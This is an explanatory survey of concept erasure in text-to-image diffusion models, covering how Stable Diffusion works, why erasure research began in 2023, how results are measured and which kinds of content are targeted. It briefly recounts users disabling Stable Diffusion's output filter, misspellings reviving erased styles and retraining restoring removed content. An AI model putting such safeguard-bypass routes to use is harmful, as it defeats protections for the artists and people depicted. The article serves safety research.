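# Suppressing sensitive concepts in text-to-image models since 2023

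## How do text-to-image models work, and what does it mean to suppress a concept?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most research on controlling what these models draw concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters. It learned from billions of captioned pictures from the web, including pornography, paintings by living artists, copyrighted cartoon characters and photographs of private people, and it can imitate much of this material. Since 2023, researchers in a field called concept erasure have tried to stop such models from drawing chosen things by changing the model itself or the way it generates a picture.

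### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that guides the generation of the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP as the text encoder, a network that OpenAI had trained separately to match pictures with captions. A denoising network, the U-Net, generates the picture.

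To train the U-Net, developers take a captioned picture, compress it, add a known amount of random noise and have the network guess what noise they added. The training objective is the squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

In the formula, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the text embedding and $t$ indicates how much noise there is. No term is specific to nudity or Van Gogh. The network learns what these look like only because doing so improves its predictions, so the parameters contain no entry for "Van Gogh" that an engineer could look up and delete.

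To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the U-Net predict the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this about 50 times. The autoencoder then expands the clean latent into a picture.

The prompt takes part in every one of these steps, through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each word of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more weight that word gets in that region. The softmax makes the weights add up to one, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range. The region then receives the weighted average of the values. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention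 Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) shows that the pixels of a bear give most weight to the word "bear", and that scaling the weights of "fluffy" up or down in a prompt for a fluffy red ball makes the ball more or less fluffy. Cross-attention is therefore an obvious place to intervene against an unwanted word.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew heat maps of each word's influence on Stable Diffusion's images and found that adjectives affect areas far beyond the objects they describe. Changing only the adjective changed the whole scene. Prompts for two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", tended to produce only one of them.

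### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that merely takes the prompt into account often follows it too loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

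The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, which leads towards a plausible picture of anything. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and can be thought of as a direction towards pictures that match the prompt better. The guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how far to go in that direction. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it deliberately overshoots that prediction. A common setting is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, so $\alpha = 1 + w$.) One network can make both predictions because its developers leave out the caption at random during training. Guidance requires a second run of the network at every step and makes the pictures less varied.

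The formula matters for concept erasure because anyone can compute the bracketed term for an unwanted concept and subtract it instead of adding it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) made this term visible by amplifying it tenfold and passing it through the decoder, and the result showed patterns of the style in question. Researchers can therefore find a concept's direction from the model's own predictions, without collecting example pictures.

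Newer models such as FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, are flow-matching transformers. They predict a velocity instead of noise, which carries a noisy latent to a finished picture along a nearly straight path and in fewer steps. They also combine text and picture in one joint attention mechanism. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that, as a result, methods that edit separate cross-attention layers do not transfer directly. However, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) applies the same guidance formula to velocities.

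### Suppression, removal and unlearning

A concept is anything that a user can request in a prompt and a viewer can recognise in a picture. The examples in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), range from the Eiffel Tower and the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to violence and freedom. According to the survey, most methods assume that concepts are at least partly separable inside the model. The heat maps of Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt how far this holds. Where it fails, suppressing one concept will also affect related ones.

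To suppress a concept is to stop a model from producing it in pictures, by any means. To remove a concept is to eliminate the model's ability to produce it, so that no rewording of the prompt or other trick can bring it back. The usual goal of "erasure" is more modest than removal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the goal roughly as ensuring that a prompt containing the concept does not yield a picture typical of it. A model can meet that standard and still retain knowledge of the concept, so separate tests are needed to check whether it does.

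Unlike concept suppression, machine unlearning in its original sense starts from a known set of training items, such as the photographs of one person who has invoked the right to erasure in European data protection law, and aims for a model that those items did not influence. The reference method is to delete the items and retrain the model from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues point out that this does not suit nudity or an artist's style, because the model may have learned these from a large part of the training data that nobody can list.

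*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that making a model unlearn particular images does not ensure that it can no longer produce the concept they show. The paper uses "removal" to mean deleting training data and its influence, which is narrower than removing a concept. Its example is CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. He appeared in the training data only in people's own photographs, but the model can still draw him. Generative models are useful because they generalise beyond their training examples, and for the same reason, deleting examples cannot guarantee that a model won't produce a concept. Conversely, a model that never produces a certain picture may still have learned from it.

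### Four places to block a request

Suppose someone types "a harbour at dusk in the style of Kelly McKernan". Gandikota and colleagues cite reports that Stable Diffusion can imitate the style of McKernan, a contemporary artist. A developer who wants to prevent this imitation can intervene in four places.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. The developer can delete McKernan's works before training begins, and a model trained without them has much less to imitate. But someone has to decide which images to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting only the copyrighted images leaves people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than Spiderman. Uncaptioned copies and works by imitators create the same problem for a painter. Filtering is also a poor response to a complaint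 that arrives after training, because the developer has to train the model again from the start. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images, which Gandikota and colleagues say took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Filtering may also miss the text encoder. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the filtering for version 2.0 did not extend to this component, which was already trained.

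A developer can also suppress a concept in the weights, by adjusting the finished model's parameters until a prompt with McKernan's name produces something else, such as a harbour in no particular style. The adjustment can be made in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word was there, while other layers contributed its features either way. So a change to cross-attention acts mainly on prompts that name the artist, while a change elsewhere also affects prompts and styles that have nothing to do with McKernan. The main advantage of editing weights is that every downloaded copy includes the edit.

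A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the generation process. The simplest way is the negative prompt, a trick from the user community. In the guidance formula, it replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one for the unwanted words, in this case the artist's name, so that each step moves away from them. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method from Schramowski and colleagues' paper, uses a third prediction for the same purpose. Both methods run in the software around the model, so anyone who runs the model at home can leave them out.

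Filters come last. A prompt filter can block any request that contains McKernan's name, but it will miss one that describes the style without the name. An output filter has to recognise the style in the finished picture, so, as Bogen and colleagues observe, the system as a whole still needs knowledge of what it is meant to withhold. Stability AI shipped the first Stable Diffusion with an output filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off because the code was public.

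That last objection doesn't apply to a company that runs the model on its own servers, because users have no access to the software. Such a company can rely on filters, changes to the generation process, or both. The case for editing weights is strongest when the weights are open. "Concept erasure" usually refers to changes to the weights or the generation process, not to filtering training data, prompts or finished pictures.

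### How researchers measure success

A paper on concept erasure has to show that the target concept stays out of the generated images and that the rest of the model still works. Nearly all of these papers use the same few measures, each of which misses enough to change how a result should be interpreted.

The usual test set for unsafe content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). To build it, Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 keywords covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched for each keyword on Lexica, an online archive of images that users had made with Stable Diffusion, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Few of them look alarming, and an automatic toxicity checker flagged only 1.5%, so a blacklist of bad words would catch very little.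 Yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time, ranging from 34% each for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. I2P doesn't include prompts from people trying to defeat a safeguard, so a good score shows how a model treats ordinary users. It also wasn't made for testing artists' styles or cartoon characters.

Researchers mostly count the failures with NudeNet, a neural network that finds and labels exposed body parts in a picture. The count depends heavily on which labels they include. Schramowski and colleagues included only exposed genitalia, but added Q16, a classifier for offensive images in general, and arrived at the 39%. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same model on the same prompts, counted pictures with several kinds of exposed body parts, and found 796 among 4,703, or about 17%. Neither figure is wrong, but the two are not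 comparable. The detectors also make mistakes. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet raises more false alarms for male genitalia than for its other labels, and checked those pictures by hand. Schramowski and colleagues estimated Q16's false alarm rate at about 9%, the same share of pictures that was still flagged under their strongest setting, so a model that scores 9% may produce almost no offensive images. Nudity detectors also don't identify the person in the picture, which is what matters most in a sexual image of a real person.

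CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. The CLIP network turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the lists. Researchers want a low score for prompts that name the target concept and a high score for all others. The measure is crude. When Gandikota and colleagues scored pictures for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Stable Diffusion's pictures scored higher (0.1592) than the real photographs (0.1561), possibly because Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP to read prompts. The edited models in the same comparison all scored between 0.1583 and 0.1594, a range so narrow that real damage could easily go unnoticed.

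FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how close generated pictures come to real ones. An image-recognition network extracts features from a large batch of each, commonly 30,000 pictures for COCO captions, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features. A lower score is better. Because FID describes whole batches, it can miss the complete loss of a rare subject, and COCO contains few subjects close to nudity or to a painter's style. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, a model with nudity erased scored better than the original, 13.68 against 14.50, and they suggest that this may be because COCO contains no nudity. FID can also differ from human judgment. Under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, it worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, but about 64% of the users surveyed by Schramowski and colleagues judged the new pictures at least as good as the old ones. Gandikota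 and colleagues measured an FID of 25.29 for the same setting. The gap between the two laboratories' results is larger than the increase in FID for either edited model in Gandikota and colleagues' table, so FID figures are worth comparing only within the same paper.

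## Why did researchers start erasing concepts in 2023?

Researchers began working on concept erasure after Stability AI released a model it could no longer control and its attempt to clean up the next version satisfied neither safety researchers nor users. In the same months, artists were asking for their work to be removed from image models, but developers had no practical way to do that after training.

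### A filter that users could switch off

Many developers were cautious about releasing image models in 2022. According to Schramowski and colleagues, some kept their models private, some offered them only through a service with guardrails, and some rigorously filtered the training data before release. Stability AI took none of these precautions with the first Stable Diffusion. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, its August 2022 announcement, the company made the weights public and left users responsible for using them legally and ethically. The main technical safeguard was the output filter, which was on by default, but the company said its parameters "can be readily adjusted".

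Users soon went from adjusting the filter to removing it. Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial from the same month that promised to show how to remove it in five seconds. Websites could leave it out too. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose images the filter normally withholds, tried them on Lexica, which had just added an image generator, and got the images, apparently without any restriction. CompVis, the research group behind the model, had warned in its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* that the training data contained adult material and that the model was not fit for products without additional safety mechanisms.

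Without the filter, people could get nudity they had not asked for. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a nationality and the word "body" for 50 countries, and generated 100 pictures for each. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training images closest to the words "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. If the model's output follows its training data this closely, cleaning the data is the obvious remedy.

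### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried that remedy in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained from scratch on images that had passed a pornography classifier from LAION, the organisation that compiled the dataset. The classifier estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe, and the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, which the company considered conservative. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the purpose was to prevent child abuse images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he wrote to users that an open model could not contain both children and pornography, so one had to be removed.

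The training took a lot of computing, though the exact amount is uncertain. Gandikota and colleagues give 150,000 processor hours for version 2.0, which is the figure on CompVis' card for version 1. The card for version 2 lists 200,000 hours, but under a heading that still refers to version 1. Both cards list 256 processors, so either figure comes to roughly a month of computing.

Filtering was only partly successful. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts from version 2.0, against 796 from version 1.4. The filter may not account for all of this reduction of almost half, because Stability AI had also changed the text encoder. Isolating the filter's effect would require training the same model with and without it, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that the cost makes such causal questions hard to settle. Version 2.0 still produced nudity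 for about 9% of the prompts, even though its developers had tried to exclude pornography.

Users meanwhile complained that the pictures had become worse. Stability AI partly agreed, acknowledging in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The classifier had rejected many harmless photographs as well as pornography. Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, for which it loosened the filter and trained the 2.0 model further on the larger selection. The filter had been both too strict and too lax, and moving the cut-off could reduce one problem only by worsening the other.

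A group of users called Unstable Diffusion accused Stability AI, OpenAI and Midjourney of restricting artistic freedom and planned to raise money for models without such limits. According to The Decoder, Mostaque answered that anyone who missed the explicit material could train the model on it again. His answer was meant to reassure users, but the possibility of retraining is also a weakness of any safeguard in a model with open weights.

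### Artists object to imitation by name

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints fantasy landscapes for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, became the best-known case of imitation. An article in MIT Technology Review, *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022), described his name as a more popular prompt than Picasso's. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reported 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts with his name, based on statistics from Lexica. That count measures demand for his style rather than harm to him, but Hyperallergic also reported that pictures falsely credited to him were crowding out his real work in internet searches. Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* recounts that Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. In January 2023 a group of artists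 sued the company.

The imitations could be convincing. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five works by an artist and one more picture, and asked how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21 and works by a similar human artist 3.16. The gap between the last two figures is too small to mean much with so few participants, but the scores suggest that the model could imitate an artist about as closely as a human artist with a similar style.

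After the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had the desired effect. It looked as if the company had given in to the artists, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI wanted to avoid legal action. Mostaque said instead that the company had not removed any artist's work, but had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a text encoder from LAION, and that OpenAI's data had contained far more artists and celebrities. If so, the company had weakened Rutkowski's style by accident and could not have done the same for the next artist who asked. Mostaque also said that removing content from a trained model is much harder than adding it. Researchers working on concept erasure set out to solve this removal problem the following year.

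Artists could also take some action without developers' help. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a tool that slightly changes a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Over 88% of the 1,156 artists who took part in the researchers' evaluation said they would like to use it. People who volunteer to evaluate such a tool are probably more worried than most artists, so the figure may not hold for artists in general. Rutkowski's pictures were already in the data, however, and Gandikota and colleagues note that the tool cannot remove a style from a model that has already learned it.

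### Copies of training images

Researchers worried about outright copying as well as imitation of style. Two studies from the winter of 2022 to 2023 showed that diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images, a behaviour called memorisation.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, drew 9,000 random captions from part of Stable Diffusion's training data, generated a picture for each, and used a copy-detection network to find the most similar training image. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a good deal of copying among these. Often the model had copied only part of an image. For instance, when a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", about one picture in five showed the same sofa from the training data. When prompts named artists, the model frequently reproduced known paintings with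 varying accuracy, and it copied the style even when it didn't copy the content.

The 1.88% figure could be too low or too high. Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed copies of the rest. But they also took their prompts from training captions, which contain stock phrases that can trigger a copy, and ordinary users may type such phrases less often.

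Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter standard and looked for near-identical copies of whole images. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Since each picture starts from different random noise, the results for one caption normally differ. If at least ten of the 500 were almost the same, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared the pictures with the original. They found over a hundred near-copies. In 58% of cases the main subject was a recognisable person, and 35% of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

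A hundred copies from 350,000 captions is a low rate, especially as the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. CompVis had already admitted on its model card that it had not removed duplicates and had noticed some memorisation as a result. Larger models may copy more. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 images from Imagen, a Google model that the public could not download, using only 1,000 captions. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is somewhat unfair because these were the 1,000 most duplicated captions, but Imagen also reproduced three images that occurred only once in its training data, while the same test on Stable Diffusion produced none.

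The early papers on concept erasure cite these studies as a motive, but the studies support the general worry about privacy and copyright more strongly than they support concept erasure itself. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable Obama who matched no photograph in the training data, so they did not count the picture as memorised. A developer can reduce copying by deleting duplicates before training, but the model could still draw Obama or paint like Rutkowski.

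### A cheap edit after training

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, one of the first papers on erasure in 2023, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues wrote, "We believe that every creator should have the right to opt out". They wanted creators to be able to do so at any time and for any image they had made. With existing techniques, honouring this right would have meant retraining the model for every request. Stability AI could perhaps pay for a month of computing to produce a new version of its product, but not to fulfil each artist's request.

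Kumari and colleagues proposed altering the finished model instead, which took about five minutes per concept. The user names a target concept and a broader anchor concept to replace it, and a short round of further training (fine-tuning) teaches the model to respond to the target as it would to the anchor. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, then produces some other cat, and a prompt for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh produces an ordinary painting of olive trees. The model generates the training pictures itself, so nobody has to search billions of images for the ones to delete. Kumari and colleagues also used a variant of the procedure to suppress individual memorised images.

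Gandikota and colleagues developed their method at about the same time. It needs only the name of the unwanted concept and 1,000 small updates to the weights. On I2P, the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 417 from version 2.0. A brief edit appeared to have suppressed more nudity than full training on filtered data, which did much to make the approach attractive. However, I2P tests only ordinary use.

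Gandikota and colleagues claimed a security advantage as well as a lower cost. An edit to the weights cannot be switched off like a filter, and they wrote in the abstract that users could not circumvent their method even with access to the weights. They concluded that it removes the concept from the parameters, "making it safe to distribute its weights". This would have let an organisation publish a model openly without the problem of August 2022, when users could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

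Elsewhere in the paper, however, the method is only "difficult to circumvent", and on their project page it is "not easy to circumvent". The difference matters because an obstacle that stops most users will not necessarily stop a determined one. The experiments support the weaker claim at most. They test prompts typed into the edited model, but not further training, which anyone with the weights can do. Kumari and colleagues did test a very mild attack, misspellings such as "Van Gough", and found that these brought a style back if the edit had changed only the text embedding. Mostaque had already told users in 2022 that they could train missing content back into a model, and Harrison Dupré reports that someone later built an image generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, against his wishes. Later researchers tested directly whether an erased concept can return.

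### Control over a finished model

Researchers also wanted to erase concepts to make models more controllable, not just safer. Before 2023, developers had little control over individual concepts once a model was trained, and the controls they had were indirect. When Stability AI changed the text encoder for Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, the model lost Greg Rutkowski's style, and the company found out only afterwards which names had stopped working. Erasure offered a way to choose what a finished model would draw, one concept at a time, even when the concepts were harmless.

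The methods give developers different choices. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generation process without changing the model's weights, takes its unwanted concepts from a plain-language list that anyone can edit, with entries such as "weapons" and "drug use". Schramowski and colleagues offered the method at four strengths because, as they put it, a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different requirements. With Kumari and colleagues' method, the developer also chooses what replaces the target, such as a generic robot instead of R2D2. For artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues recommend a narrow edit that takes effect mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name, because one artist may want protection from imitation while another is happy to be imitated. For nudity, they recommend a broad edit that works whatever the wording.

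Gandikota and colleagues tested how precise this control was in an experiment unrelated to safety. They made ten edited models, each with a different everyday object erased, such as a golf ball, a parachute or a French horn. They then generated 500 pictures of every object with each model and had an image classifier identify them. The edits mostly worked. On average, the classifier's success rate on the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but its success rate on the other nine objects also fell, from 78% to 63%. The model edited to erase churches still produced recognisable ones more than half the time, and in some cases it had removed only the crosses. Developers could therefore target a single concept, but they could not yet erase it without affecting others.

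Another question is who should have this control. A setting like the one in Safe Latent Diffusion can differ from user to user, while an edit to the weights applies the developer's choice to everyone who downloads the model. People who called the filtering of version 2.0 censorship have at least as much reason to object to erasure, particularly if it is as permanent as Gandikota and colleagues hoped. Mostaque favoured having the company supply a plain base model, which he compared to a pizza base, and letting users add what they like. That works for harmless styles and subjects, but it offers no protection when the addition itself is dangerous, as with pornography in a model that can draw children.

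### Which reasons still hold in 2026

Many of the leading image generators are now closed services. Their users can't remove the filter, so that reason for editing weights no longer applies. Takedown requests are also easier to handle. If an artist objects to imitation, the company can block the name in prompts within minutes, without risk to anything else the model draws, and can lift the block just as fast. Kumari and colleagues compared their five-minute edit with retraining, but for a closed service, blocking a name takes less work than either. A block on names misses prompts that only describe the style, so a company might still want an edited model as one of several safeguards.

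The problems with filtering data have changed less. For both open and closed models, filtering still comes too late for a concept discovered after training, and a strict classifier can still remove harmless pictures along with harmful ones. The 200,000 hours of training are a drawback only when filtering is used to repair an existing model, because a developer building a new one has to do the first training run anyway.

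Memorisation also remains a problem, even in closed models. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from Midjourney v4, a closed service, and found that even models trained on deduplicated data can reproduce an image largely intact. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the safety of diffusion models, still lists the extraction of training data among the risks and the removal of duplicates among the defences. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats memorisation as both a privacy and a copyright problem. But developers can address copying without erasing concepts. They can remove duplicates before training, and a closed service can also compare its images with known originals before delivering them.

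The original reason for erasing concepts still applies to developers who publish their weights. Anyone can remove the filters from such a model, so a safeguard meant to reach every user has to be in the training data or the weights. In *Stable Safety*, Stability AI still commits to releasing its models with their parameters, and presents this openness as a safety measure because it lets researchers and authorities examine how a model works.

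## Which kinds of content do the methods target?

An edit to open weights applies to every user, so the developer's choice of what to erase matters a lot. The methods place few limits on that choice, since most need only a word or some example pictures and work the same way for "nudity" as for "wine".

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, sort the usual targets into five groups: objects, celebrities, artists' styles, intellectual property and content that is "not safe for work". The last group lumps nudity together with violence, although people object to the two for different reasons, and the scheme has no place for memorised images or social bias. A finer division has eight kinds:

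| Kind of content | Typical targets | Whom suppression protects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | "nudity", "naked person", "erotic" | Users who did not ask for it; people in the pictures | Policy and taste; law and consent if the picture shows a child or a real person |
| Violence, horror, hate, self-harm, illegal acts | Bloodshed, guns, drugs, "shock" | Viewers, vulnerable users, groups under attack | Mostly policy, sometimes law |
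| Artists' styles | Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso | Artists and their income | Consent; disputed copyright claims |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Batman | Rights holders | Copyright and trademark law |
| Individual memorised images | A photograph that the model copies almost exactly | Photographers and the people they photographed | Copyright and privacy |
| Real people's faces | Barack Obama, Taylor Swift | The person in the picture | Consent, privacy, deception |
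| Ordinary objects | Church, parachute, cat | Nobody | Testing a method |
| Social bias | A profession that the model always draws as one sex | Groups that the model stereotypes or leaves out | Fairness |

Only some of these reasons are legal. In many countries, adults may legally view nude images of other adults, so a developer who suppresses all nudity is usually following company policy or trying not to offend. Law and consent matter most when the image shows a child, or a real person who never agreed to it. The papers' targets rarely reflect this difference. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erase the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", which apply to a marble Venus as well as to pornography. Similarly, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, chose guns, knives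 and drugs as "inappropriate objects" to erase from FLUX, although knives and drugs also have ordinary uses in cooking and medicine.

Memorised images are unusual because the objection is to reproducing one particular picture, such as a photographer's picture of a sofa, and not to showing its subject. Of the 26 methods Kim and Qi list in their overview, they describe only AMG as a way to prevent memorisation. They also mention Geom-Erasing, which suppresses watermarks and other hidden signals.

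Some methods target harmless objects, such as the tench (a freshwater fish), churches, parachutes and garbage trucks in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026). Researchers use such objects because image classifiers recognise them easily. *AEGIS* (2026), for example, takes its objects from Imagenette, a collection of ten classes that are easy to tell apart. Moon and colleagues left objects out of their benchmark because they thought it unrealistic to erase something as general as a car. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) gives each of ten everyday things a "safe" replacement, such as milk for wine or a dog for a cat. "Safe" here means only that the researchers chose the replacement, since they also replace umbrellas with swords.

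### Bias: changing the proportions

Social bias differs from the other kinds because there is no concept to suppress. If a model draws nearly every doctor as a man, the developer wants to change how often men and women appear when the prompt mentions neither. Erasing men or doctors from the model would not help, because users still want pictures of both.

Xie and colleagues warn that models can amplify biases of gender, race and age. Some editing methods can change what a model shows by default, using much the same techniques as erasure. One of them, TIME, alters the cross-attention layers so that pictures show the attributes the developer wants, as Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Bias editing therefore mainly controls a model's defaults, and a user who types "a male doctor" should still get one. Success depends on the proportions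 of different groups in the pictures, and someone has to decide which proportions are right, whether equal numbers, the shares in a country's actual workforce, or something else.

Bias can also be part of another target, such as nudity. Suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion hides the differences in nudity between nationalities that Schramowski and colleagues found, but the rest of what the model has learned about those nationalities may not change.

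### Targets with and without a name

Cai and colleagues call Pikachu and Elon Musk narrow concepts, and "sexual" and "violent" broad ones. Pikachu looks much the same in every picture, and people who want him usually type his name. But violence can be bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. In Cai and colleagues' examples, two earlier methods suppressed the bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. They argue that this happens because such methods represent a broad concept with a single signal, which covers only part of it.

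The method from Cai and colleagues starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a nude couple in a dressing room and the same couple in casual clothes. It generates pictures from both prompts and groups the differences into clusters, each representing one form of the concept. They prepared 400 prompts for each harmful concept and 100 for each style or character, which gives a rough idea of how much more work it takes to specify a broad target.

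Names also make it easier to find a replacement. "Cat" is an obvious anchor concept for Grumpy Cat, but nudity has no obvious counterpart. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) uses an empty prompt as the anchor. *VisualErase* (2026) instead uses 109 nude images, each paired with a clothed version of the same person in the same pose and scene. For Taylor Swift, it uses 50 pairs that replace her with another person but keep the pose, clothing and scene. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) also adds images to the text, because text alone often fails to separate a concept from others entangled with it.

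Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that even after unlearning "Superman", a model may still produce a figure who looks like him when prompted for a man in blue tights and a red cape.

The mostly innocuous wording of the I2P prompts suggests that targets without a name are more likely to appear without being requested. How much the prompt reveals about the target depends on the harm. The method in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for the target with both a text probe and an image probe. It has difficulty with self-harm and hate when the image probe is removed, because prompts often express them through metaphor. Removing the text probe makes it worse on illegal acts and harassment, because the image alone does not always identify them, as when one person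 hands another an envelope that may or may not contain a bribe.

### Context and combinations

Whether a naked body is acceptable in a picture depends on what the picture is for. A leaflet on breast cancer, a Renaissance painting and a pornographic photograph can all show the same body part, but NudeNet only counts body parts. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure* reports 1,234 exposed regions in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including 391 female breasts and 330 armpits. Covering an armpit lowers the total as much as covering a breast, though few people would call an armpit sexual.

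Other pictures, such as one of children drinking wine, are objectionable only because they combine subjects that are harmless on their own. Nie and colleagues point out that no established list of such combinations exists and that a single theme can take many forms, so blocking "kids drink wine" still allows "boys drink beer". They compiled ten themes, including underage smoking and drink-driving, with 100 combinations for each.

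Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built a larger test set called TwoHamsters from 51 pairs of harmless things. For example, a syringe next to white powder suggests drug use, and milk with a banana is a sexual joke to viewers who know it. They tested nine methods, from simple prompt instructions to edits of the weights, on ten of the pairs in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Before any intervention, only 6% of the pictures that contained both things avoided the unsafe meaning. The best method raised this to 15%. The model's success with prompts that involved neither thing fell from 89% to between 67% and 78%. Suppressing syringes altogether would be more effective, but it would also block harmless uses, such as illustrating a vaccination campaign.

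The most serious cases combine kinds of content that can be lawful or harmless separately. Pictures of children are lawful, and so is adult pornography in many countries, but sexual pictures of children are a crime. A portrait of a real person and a nude may both be harmless until someone puts the person's face on the nude body. A developer has to suppress the combination or give up one of its parts, as Stability AI tried to do with pornography in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

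### What recent papers test

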